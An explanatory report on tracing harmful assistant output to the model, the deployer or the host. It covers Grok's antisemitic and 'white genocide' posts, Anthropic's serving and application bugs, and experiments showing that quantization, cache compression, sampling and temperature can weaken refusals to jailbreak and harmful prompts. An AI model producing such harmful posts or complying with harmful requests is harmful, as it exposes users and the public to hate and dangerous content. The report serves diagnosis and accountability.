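# Attributing harmful AI behavior to the model, the deployer or the inference provider

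## The parties and layers between a trained model and its user

An AI assistant is rarely the work of one company. One organization trains the model, another may run it on its computers and sell access, and the business whose name is on the app often did neither. When the assistant gives a harmful answer, somebody has to find out which part failed and which company is responsible. Engineers need to find the failed part to repair the product, and an injured person, who cares mostly about which company is responsible, usually cannot establish that without finding it too.

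In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed an outdated line in the system prompt (the standing instructions an application adds to the start of every conversation), not the underlying language model. The line led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. Czopek (2025) writes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training and the material it aggregates probably also played a role. Both accounts can be true, since another model might not have produced such remarks under the same instruction. Because xAI had both trained the model and written the prompt, the cause mattered mainly for deciding what to repair. If separate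 companies had done those jobs, it would also have mattered for deciding who should pay for the harm.

### One request, from message to reply

A model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training, and its architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that uses those numbers. The developer is the organization that trained the model and released it or sells access to it. A model by itself is only a file, so other software has to feed it text and collect its output, and that software can change the answer.

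When a user types a question into a travel company's booking assistant, the travel company is the deployer, the business that uses the model to serve users, and it controls the application layer. Its software puts the system prompt before the question, adds any stored information about the customer, lists the tools the model may call (such as a flight search) and may filter the message. The same software usually also has to resend the earlier conversation, because the weights retain nothing from one request to the next. Anything missing from the resent text cannot affect the next answer.

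The bundle then goes to the inference provider, the organization that runs the weights and sells access to the outputs, which may also be the developer. The serving stack is everything the provider uses to turn a request into output. Routing software picks a machine. A chat template, a rule for laying out a conversation, converts the messages into a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the exact format the model was trained on. The server has a context limit, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, and if the sequence is too long, it returns an error or cuts something.

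Next the inference engine, the program that does the arithmetic, runs the tokens through the weights and computes a probability for every possible next token. Some hosts use quantization, storing the weights in fewer bits to save memory and money, which can shift those probabilities. A sampling rule picks one token, the engine appends it, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The engine caches some results to avoid repeating work. A parser then separates the reply text from any requests to use a tool. The travel company's software carries out those requests, may filter the reply, and shows it to the user.

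The developer controls the weights and the specification for running them, the inference provider controls the serving stack, and the deployer controls the application. These areas of control overlap. A deployer can usually adjust parts of the serving stack through settings sent with each request, and an inference provider that cuts a long conversation is editing the deployer's text. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that no single entity controls the whole chain. It adds that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they customize the model for the settings where harm occurs.

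### Model faults, serving faults and application faults

One workable way to classify faults is by what must be corrected to stop the harm, because this can be tested. A model fault is harmful behavior that still occurs when the weights run as the developer specifies. A serving fault disappears when the same weights run with the same input on a correct serving stack. An application fault disappears when the deployer corrects only the application layer.

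The symptoms users see are a poor guide to which of these faults caused them. In March 2026 Anthropic began looking into complaints that Claude had got worse in products such as Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product and says the inference layer was unaffected. First, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. It then introduced a bug while trying to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software was meant to clear the reasoning once but did so again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Finally, the company added a system prompt line that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop from that line. The bug made Claude seem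 forgetful, but it was an application fault, because the application was telling the server to discard the text and an update to Claude Code fixed it.

Each change affected a different portion of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. This account comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot inspect the layers it describes. Although Anthropic controlled every layer, it needed over a week to find and confirm the cause of the reasoning bug, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce.

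One incident can also have causes in several layers. If xAI's account is right, Grok's outburst was an application fault, because removing the instruction would have prevented it. It was also a model fault if the official weights, run to specification, produce such posts when given that instruction. Because sampling can produce different replies to the same request, a bad serving setting may only make a harmful reply more frequent. In that case, the weights and the host each account for part of the rate.

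The definitions have two weaknesses. First, when either of two faults would have caused the harm on its own, fixing only one does not prevent it, so a tester who tries one fix at a time will wrongly rule out both. Second, a good enough filter would stop almost any harmful reply, so almost any incident can look like an application fault. The test identifies causes, but whether the deployer should have had that filter is a legal question.

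### Who can see what, in four hosting arrangements

Finding the cause takes logs, control over settings and sometimes the weights themselves. Who has these depends on how the model reaches the deployer.

| Arrangement | Logs on the serving side | Serving settings | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer serves its own model | Developer; the deployer may see its own stored requests and replies | Developer, apart from options it offers customers | Developer |
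| Cloud company resells the model | Cloud company, where it retains data | Cloud company, apart from options it offers customers | Developer; the cloud company runs a copy |
| Independent host serves open weights | Host, and any gateway in between | Host; a gateway lets the deployer choose among hosts | Anyone can inspect the published files, but only the host can inspect the copy it runs |
| Deployer runs the weights | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

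When the developer serves its own model, it holds nearly all the evidence. The customer can see part of it. OpenAI, for example, saves responses for 30 days by default, shows them to the customer on a log page, and lets the customer turn the storage off.

When a cloud company resells a model, the model's developer may not be able to see the conversations users have with it. Amazon's cloud business AWS sells other companies' models through Bedrock, and the developers of those models have no access to the accounts where they run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. For Claude Fable 5 and its two successors, AWS keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days and may review them, but does not pass them to Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. For Claude Opus 4.8, it keeps nothing. To examine a harmful conversation on Bedrock, a developer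 would therefore have to get the text from the customer, who may not have saved it.

Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, allow the widest choice of host. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that 23 of the 29 providers in their sample offered the Chinese model family DeepSeek-V3/R1. They argue that a customer buys a "service object", defined by factors including the host, context limit, interface, reliability and date, and that the model's name specifies few of these. The name does not even prove that the host runs the published weights, since the host may have quantized or fine-tuned them. Several of the paper's authors work for a service that routes requests among hosts, so they have a commercial interest in hosts differing. OpenRouter, a similar gateway, has the same kind of interest. Its *Provider Variance* announces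 endpoints restricted to hosts with a good record of accurate tool calls.

A gateway such as OpenRouter adds another party, which chooses the host for each request. By default, OpenRouter weighs price, speed, reliability and tool-call quality, then picks randomly among the top hosts, favoring the better ones. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, customers can choose which hosts to use, which quantization levels to accept, whether a backup host may step in, and whether hosts may store data. A business that keeps the defaults may not know which host produced a given reply unless it recorded the host at the time. Requiring hosts that store no data protects users' privacy but leaves the business without evidence it may later want.

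A deployer that runs the weights itself can see everything and is solely responsible for the serving stack, but it may still not know its own settings. Ollama, a popular program for running open weights, sets its default context limit according to the machine's graphics memory. Ollama's *Context length* lists defaults of about 4,000 tokens below 24 GiB and 256,000 at 48 GiB or more. The same weights in the same program can therefore retain all of a long conversation on one computer but lose most of it on another.

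Deployers can always keep their own records, but these are usually incomplete. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) notes that businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, configuration and retrieved documents that shaped the result.

### A hypothetical case: the cooking assistant

In this invented case, a developer publishes open weights with a specification that includes a context limit. An independent host serves the model with a shorter limit and silently drops the oldest text when a conversation exceeds it. A business runs a cooking assistant on that host. Early in a long conversation, a user mentions a peanut allergy. The host has dropped that message by the time the user asks for a dinner recipe. The recipe contains peanuts, and the user has a severe allergic reaction.

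This scenario is technically plausible. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a page from a third-party course on Ollama, says that the program removes the oldest messages until the rest fit and gives no warning at the normal log level. OpenRouter's *Message Transforms* says that the service instead cuts from the middle of the prompt by default on endpoints with a limit of 8,192 tokens or less. On its other endpoints, an overlong request returns an error unless the customer has turned truncation on. OpenAI's *Module*, a programming reference page, lists an error as the default and dropping the oldest items as an option. An error would have prevented the injury in the cooking case, though it would have annoyed the user. Li and colleagues therefore treat context length as a threshold. A host can handle a request only if its window *W* is at least *w*, the number of tokens the request needs. In the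 cooking case, *W* had fallen below *w* and nobody was notified.

This looks like a serving fault, but confirming that requires running the same weights on the whole conversation. If the new recipe leaves out the peanuts, it was a serving fault. If it still contains them, there is also a model fault. The business may share responsibility because it left a life-threatening fact in the running conversation, when it could have stored the allergy separately and sent it with every request, or checked each recipe against it. The developer never saw the conversation and had no control over the host's limit.

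### Some legal vocabulary

A user who sues the host for negligence has to show that the host failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the reaction. Under strict liability, the user doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but must still show that there was a defect and that it caused the injury. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies to take safety seriously*, reports growing support for applying strict liability to AI developers and warns that it could curtail open-source AI.

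Under joint and several liability, the injured person may claim the whole sum from any one of the liable parties, who then divide it among themselves. If the host and the cooking business are both liable and the host is bankrupt, the user can collect everything from the business. The business may then claim the host's share from the host, which is called recourse. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points to the difficulty of proving each company's contribution when one supplied the data, another trained the model, a third fine-tuned it and a fourth deployed it. Joint and several liability largely spares the injured person from having to prove this, but the companies will need the logs to prove it when they argue over recourse.

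The word "deployer" has more than one meaning. In ordinary speech, and in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, it means the business that adapts a model to some use and offers it to people. The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as whoever uses an AI system "under its authority", and calls a company that develops a system and markets it under its own name a "provider". A cooking business that sells the assistant under its own brand may therefore be a provider under the Act. An inference provider is not one merely because it runs the weights. Incident databases also have "deployer" and "developer" fields, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that these are defined differently from the Act's terms.

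## How serving infrastructure can change what a model does

An inference provider can change what a model does without changing its weights. It can send a request to the wrong machine, make small arithmetic errors, choose badly among candidate tokens, truncate the conversation, format it in a way the model wasn't trained on, or omit a filter the developer assumed would be there. Most of the time, the result is just a worse answer. Someone investigating an injury needs to know whether these faults can also produce a dangerous answer, but there is much less evidence on that.

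### Anthropic's three bugs of August and September 2025

The most detailed public account of serving faults is Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), which describes three bugs that overlapped in the summer of 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through two resellers, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and the bugs affected these channels very unequally.

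| Bug | Models and dates | What users saw | Effect on resellers' platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sonnet 4, from August 5; main fix September 4 | Weaker answers, often several in a row | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock; under 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
| Output corruption | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25–September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies; syntax errors in code | None |
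| Sampling | Haiku 3.5, late August to September 4; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 traffic | Poor word choices that came and went | None |

The routing bug arose while Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of a million tokens. The routing software sent some ordinary requests to those servers, which had the wrong configuration for them. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing (how traffic spreads over machines) increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server would probably be sent there again. Some users therefore had consistent problems while others noticed none. A business that tested Sonnet 4 on Vertex AI that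 week would almost certainly have found nothing wrong, and that result would have been accurate for that platform.

The corruption bug was the easiest to recognize. A faulty performance setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a reply to an English question might contain a Thai word. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters when it deploys new software.

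After the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the server normally discards the unlikely ones and draws from the rest. Under top-p sampling, it keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. Finding those tokens exactly takes time, so Anthropic used an approximate method that should have missed at most a few improbable ones. The sampling bug occurred because a flaw in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token.

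Anthropic had added a workaround for a related symptom in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had been hiding the deeper flaw. Whether the flaw appeared depended on how many requests the server was processing together and whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

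Anthropic took about a month to fix the routing bug. Its benchmarks and safety evaluations had missed the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Willison (2025) quotes the company as also citing its privacy controls, which limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly ones that users have not submitted as feedback. The symptoms differed across platforms and seemed contradictory. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody connected the two at first.

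The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic found the problems only after numerous reports from users. The diagnosis then kept changing. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs on September 9 and added Opus 3 to the affected models three days later, and the September 17 postmortem described three bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code.

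Anthropic describes all of this as a loss of quality, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone was harmed. But the sampling bug shows how harm could happen. Suppose a model facing a dangerous request gives 90% probability to a token that opens a refusal and 8% to "Sure". A correct sampler opens with the refusal about nine times in ten. A sampler that drops the top token opens with "Sure" about 80% of the time, because "Sure" has 8 of the remaining 10 percentage points. Once a model has begun to comply, it is more likely to continue. Anthropic's safety evaluations showed no sign of this, but they also missed the degradation that users had noticed, so they are only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

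### Missing text and missing reasoning

When a server silently drops the oldest messages from a complete conversation, as in the hypothetical cooking case, the user sees a fluent reply that ignores something they said. The server also cuts a reply off partway if the host sets the maximum length lower than the task needs. A person reading a chat window will usually notice, but an application waiting for a complete tool call may mishandle a partial one. The cutoff also removes any safety warning the model would have put at the end.

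Models that reason before answering also need their earlier reasoning in context, and any layer between the user and the weights can lose it. In the Claude Code problems of March and April 2026, the application discarded it, while the inference layer worked correctly. This also stopped the server from reusing cached work, which Anthropic thinks is why some customers hit their usage limits early, and to them that must have looked like a separate problem. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. When Anthropic later gave its own models the faulty code and the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

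The other two changes were deliberate. On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking could make the interface look frozen. It reversed this on April 7 after complaints. On April 16 it added the system prompt line that limited the length of replies, after weeks of internal testing found no regression. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and it withdrew the line on April 20.

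These were application faults only because the application made the changes. Claude Code sends the effort level with each request. If an application sends no level, the provider's default applies, and a provider that lowered that default would cause the same decline. Likewise, a host that discarded old reasoning on its own initiative would cause the same forgetfulness. In either case, a user could not tell whether the application or the provider was responsible.

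According to Fortune (2026), an AI executive at the chip maker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and cybersecurity professionals warned that the quality of its code had become dangerously poor. That warning is the closest either Anthropic episode comes to serious harm, since insecure code can also hurt people who don't use Claude, but the professionals did not report any actual damage.

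### Safeguards outside the weights

Some of a commercial assistant's safety comes from components outside the model. A developer may run a separate classifier that reads each prompt or reply and blocks the dangerous ones. Meta's Llama Guard, for instance, is a different model from Llama, with its own weights. If a host serves only the main model, users see any harmful replies it produces, including ones the developer's own product might have blocked. Whether this counts as a serving fault depends on what the developer specified. A host that omits a required filter has departed from the specification, but the omission is hard to call a fault if the developer never mentioned a filter.

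In constrained decoding, the server allows only tokens that fit a required format, such as a form with named fields. If the host omits this constraint, the application may receive a malformed tool call and fail or, worse, misread it. But the constraint can also cause harm. If a form accepts only a drug name and a dose, the model cannot answer that the patient should not take the drug. The business that designed the form is then probably more to blame than the host that enforced it.

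### Grok in 2025 and ChatGPT in 2023

The two best-known cases of an assistant suddenly going wrong involve Grok, and xAI blamed its own software both times. In May 2025, Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14 had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The company promised further checks and, IT-Online reports, began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review them.

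That did not prevent the "MechaHitler" posts two months later. According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update late on July 7 to code upstream of the bot restored deprecated instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts, and the update stayed live for 16 hours. News reports, including The Decoder's, instead attributed the posts to a faulty system prompt. A published prompt is of limited use to an outside investigator if other code can add text to it before the model reads it.

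xAI says both incidents began in the application layer. Both produced plainly harmful output within hours, which no one has shown of Anthropic's bugs. xAI's explanation is also convenient for the company, since a bad line of text is easier to fix than a bad model. And because xAI controls every layer, it is in effect investigating itself.

An older infrastructure fault did expose people to harm. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced this to a bug in an open-source library that ChatGPT used to fetch cached user data. If someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the data meant for them could go to the next person whose request used the same connection. OpenAI said the bug may also have exposed payment details, such as names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the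 ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The language model played no part in the failure, so the incident is little evidence about whether serving faults make models behave dangerously.

### What quantization does to refusals

The best evidence on that question comes from experiments, and researchers have studied quantization the most. Quantizing a model to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of 16 values. If the original weights are *W*, the host runs *W* + *E*, where *E* is the rounding error. The quantized copy takes up about a quarter of the space and usually does ordinary tasks nearly as well, but often nobody checks anything else.

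Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether checking a compressed model's text quality is enough to catch a loss of safety. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, across six models with up to about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). In nine combinations, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, so an operator who checked only quality could have approved all nine. The worst case was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model compressed with GPTQ, a common 4-bit method. GPTQ and another 4-bit method, AWQ, accounted for seven of the nine failures but only 11 of the 51 combinations. Several gentler formats, from 8 bits down to a 4-bit one called Q4_K_M, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points.

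Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected about 322,000 responses from nine models and found that 4-bit AWQ quantization left the attack success rate the same or lower in seven of them. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

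Both results can be right if the number of bits is a poor basis for generalizing, which is roughly what Kaya (2026) found in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*. Kaya compared 4-bit copies of three small models with the originals, using 8-bit copies as a check on ordinary variation. One test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. An automated judge rated 18.0% of the original Qwen2.5-3B's continuations as harmful, compared with 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's. Human labels on a sample gave a larger but much less certain increase of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Much of the disagreement between the judge and the human labels came from a 128-token limit on replies, which cut many of them off just as they began to comply.

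In the other test, on 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around safety training), the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffled rounding errors and random noise sometimes raised harmful compliance and sometimes lowered it, with an average effect close to zero. Kaya also built versions with weights *W* + *aE*, where *E* is the real rounding error and *a* was −1, ½, 1 or 2. Harmful compliance changed almost linearly with *a*, by 4.6 points per unit for the Qwen model and −7.2 for the Llama model. The direction of the change therefore depends on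 the particular rounding error in a particular copy. Two hosts can both advertise a 4-bit version of the same model and differ in how often it refuses, so a safety test of one version is weak evidence about the other. The exact effect sizes warrant some caution because Kaya tested only three small models and was the only human labeler, but the comparison with random noise is a strength that the earlier audits lacked.

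Hosts can also compress the KV cache, where the server stores intermediate results for text the model has already read. This leaves the published weights unchanged, so inspecting them would not reveal the compression. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested this compression on eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%. In vLLM, a widely used inference engine, one standard 8-bit cache format flipped 30.3% of Qwen-2.5-7B's decisions, about 150 times the rate in a simulation of plain 8-bit rounding.

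No single cache bit width was safe for every model. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, the same Qwen model's perplexity rose from 6.52 at 16 bits to 1,803 at 6 bits, which is gibberish, while most of the other models hardly changed at 6 bits. A cache setting that removes a seventh of the refusals but leaves the prose intact is more worrying because it is harder to notice. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, found the same combination of low perplexity and weakened safety when they quantized models by standard methods. The cache problem seems fixable, since Xu and colleagues recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals by giving some layers more precision, using no more than 7% extra memory.

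### Temperature and batching

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*. If a model opens with a refusal 90% of the time and with compliance 10% of the time at *T* = 1, halving the temperature squares the odds of refusal from 9:1 to 81:1, making refusal almost certain. If those odds were reversed, the same change would make compliance almost certain. So no temperature is safe in general. *Q-resafe* (2025) shows a Llama 2 model that gave a safe answer at a temperature of 0.9 and an unsafe one at 0.7, although a single pair of samples could differ by chance.

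Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured the effect on a larger scale by giving each of four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random draws). Depending on the model, the decision to refuse, partly comply or comply changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts. Most of those prompts still had a clear majority decision, and the rate of full compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, perhaps because the output had become less coherent. In the model that Larsen examined most closely, the instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, where the right answer is unclear, while decisions on the 15 self-harm prompts were very stable. Prasad and Pal likewise found that higher temperatures made vulnerable models much less consistent but changed the average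 success of attacks only modestly. They also found that temperature and quantization did not systematically make each other's effects worse. An investigator can therefore conclude very little from a single rerun that produces a safe answer.

A model's output can also depend slightly on other customers' requests. Hosts process several requests together in a batch, and batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round at each step, (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ in the last digits from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and this occasionally changes which token the model picks. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) looked for safety decisions that changed for this reason. Automated scoring suggested a rate of 0.51% on safety prompts, but manual review found that only 17 of 63 suspicious cases were real changes,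 which lowered the overall rate to about 0.16%.

Across a larger set of 15 models, results changed from compliance to refusal about twice as often as from refusal to compliance. To check the mechanism, Kadadekar reran 55 sensitive cases. The standard software changed 22 of the results, and a version whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch changed none. At 0.16% of requests, the effect is far too rare to be the first explanation to consider in most investigations, but it can still change many results in a service that handles a very large number of requests.

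### How much serious harm serving faults have caused

There is very little direct evidence that serving faults have seriously hurt anyone. None of the incidents above links a physical injury or a large financial loss to a model that misbehaved because of its host. The experiments show that serving choices can substantially weaken refusals in some models, but compliance with laboratory test prompts is not evidence that anyone was hurt. Most of the models tested are small, and the steepest drop in refusals was in a model with 1 billion parameters. The results may not hold for frontier models on professionally run services.

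The experiments may also be measuring the wrong kind of harm. Nearly all of them test whether a model still refuses malicious requests, so they would not detect the injuries that a serving fault seems most likely to cause. Those happen when someone makes a reasonable request, such as for a recipe without peanuts, and gets a wrong answer because the server lost a sentence or picked a bad token.

The lack of recorded cases is not very reassuring. Anthropic took weeks to notice faults in a system it controlled completely, even though thousands of programmers were complaining publicly. A person who gets one bad medical answer from an app on a small host cannot know that the server dropped half the conversation, and will probably blame the AI. Unless somebody kept the request and can run it again elsewhere, the case will be recorded as a model error or not recorded at all.

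## Finding the faulty layer by controlled comparison

An investigator who has the original request and access to the servers can look for the faulty layer by reproducing the failure, changing one layer, and checking whether the failure stops. This is fairly easy when the fault appears every time. Most real cases are harder, because the logs are missing something that mattered or because the system answers the same request differently from one run to the next. A customer without access to the servers can only test the service from outside, which gives weaker evidence.

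### Saving the evidence

The investigator should save everything about the request before anyone updates the system. The most valuable item is the exact sequence of token IDs, the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, because the stored conversation may differ from what the model received. In the cooking case, comparing the two would show that the peanut allergy mentioned in the business's copy of the conversation was missing from the token sequence.

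The replay also needs the versions of the weights and the engine, the hardware, the numerical precision and the sampling settings, including the random seed. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) recommends that anyone using a gateway also record the routing policy, the host that served each request, and whether retries or backup hosts were allowed. For services run by someone else, it recommends recording the date and any "system fingerprint", an identifier that lets customers notice when the provider changes its system.

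A log of the settings the application sent is not enough, because the host may not have applied them. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, found that some hosts cut replies off before they reached the length limit set in the request. In its tests of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning effort setting from OpenRouter, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same.

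Errors from the serving software can also be mistaken for model behavior. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) asked small models to call tools. For two model families, Phi-3 and Gemma-3, Ollama returned an error before the model ran. The test software retried without success, then saved a generic failure message as if the model had written it. A reader of the transcript would have concluded that these models never call tools and blamed the weights, even though the requests never reached them. The same weights ran under another engine, llama.cpp.

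The hardest thing to save is the state of the server's cache, which later requests with the same opening can reuse. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this reuse with random sampling turned off and one request at a time. Repeated runs matched in every token without reuse, but with reuse the reply could depend on what earlier requests had left in the cache, which no log of the request would show. When the researchers restored the cache to the same state, the replies were repeatable again. An investigator who cannot restore the cache can at least replay the request with reuse on and off.

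### Replaying the request and swapping layers

The next step is to reproduce the failure on the original system. Until that works, a good reply from another system proves little. The investigator also needs the same build of the application the user had. When Anthropic was investigating the bug that discarded Claude's reasoning, an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed that reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so the company missed it even when testing external builds.

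The investigator then sends the same input to a reference deployment, a trusted installation of the official weights that follows the developer's specification. A common choice is Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is slower than commercial engines but simpler. Epoch AI suggests that the developer's own API could also be used. If the failure recurs about as often on the reference, the host's serving stack is probably not the cause, and the investigator can edit the application's text to tell whether the weights or the application is responsible. If the failure disappears, the investigator swaps parts of the serving stack one at a time.

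| What the investigator swaps | What stays the same | What the swap can expose |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, stored memory or tool list | Weights and serving stack | An instruction that provokes the harm |
| Chat template, by building the token sequence by hand | Conversation, weights and engine | Missing or garbled formatting |
| Inference engine | Token sequence, weights and settings | Hidden defaults or faulty arithmetic |
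| Precision of the weights or cache | Engine and token sequence | Compression that changes the answer |
| Output parser, by reading the raw output | Everything up to the last token | A tool call that the server discarded |
| The host's copy of the weights | Serving stack and token sequence | Altered or wrong weights |

Each swap must change only one thing, which is easy to get wrong. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) compared five ways of running a model. Four loaded identical weights, but Ollama loaded its own copy in a different file format, so the comparison could not show whether the engine or the file caused Ollama's different scores.

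Pape and colleagues traced some differences to single settings. They ran the same models on five engines, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 78.5% on school math problems under Transformers but only 61.9% under Ollama. Ollama had added an extra start-of-text token, even though the researchers had set it to leave the prompt unchanged, and it penalized repetition by default, which hurts long calculations. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Engine choice also changed this model's vulnerability to jailbreak prompts by 8.9 points, so safety failures may need similar tracing.

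Those two gains add up to 19 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so the effects probably overlap. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same two corrections gained 8.3 and 1.7 points, which together nearly equal its 9.9-point gap. An investigator can't know beforehand whether the effects will add up, so they should also test the corrections in combination.

Two changes that are harmless separately can also cause a failure together. Anthropic found that its limit on the length of Claude's replies hurt coding quality when combined with other prompt changes. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, cache reuse changed the course of 37% of multi-step tasks with 16-bit model weights and 83% with 4-bit weights. Accuracy did not measurably change in a related test on math problems, so the replies mostly differed without getting worse. Still, someone who tested cache reuse only on the 16-bit copy would have badly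 underestimated its effect on the 4-bit copy.

Testing every combination of *k* two-way settings takes 2ᵏ configurations, or 32 for five settings. Two shorter series of tests find most of the same problems. The first starts from the failing system and restores one setting at a time to its reference value. The second starts from the reference system and introduces the host's settings one at a time. If two settings cause the failure only in combination, restoring either one fixes it, but introducing either one alone has no effect. If either setting is enough to cause the failure by itself, restoring only one has no effect, which wrongly suggests that neither is at fault, and the second series is needed to identify them.

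Once the engine is the suspect, engineers can compare its internal calculations with the reference. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, describe a bug in vLLM that applied a restricted form of attention to every layer of Google's Gemma 3 model. Accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 30% with no error message, and developers misdiagnosed the problem for months. Their tool, EKKA, runs both systems and computes an error ratio for each component:

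*R* = ‖suspect output − full-precision reference output‖ / ‖low-precision reference output − full-precision reference output‖

The ratio's denominator is the error that rounding alone would cause. Working components had ratios near 1, nearly all below 1.5, while faulty ones had ratios from about 3 to over 1,000. EKKA looks for the first component after which the ratio stays high. On 17 real bugs, its list of three suspects included the right component on the first attempt 80% of the time, at about $30 per case. EKKA is less suited to bugs that depend on how simultaneous requests interact, so it might well have missed Anthropic's sampling bug of August 2025.

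### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes trying to make the model call tools as reliably on vLLM as on Moonshot's own service. The engineer used Moonshot's public test for hosts, which has about 4,000 requests, some of which don't require a tool. The official service made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. The first vLLM run attempted 248, of which 218 were valid.

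In most of the failed cases, the model had produced ordinary text instead of a tool call. The engineer built the prompt outside vLLM, using the template function that came with the model, and sent it to a lower-level interface that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared with the same weights and engine, so the problem lay in how vLLM was using the template.

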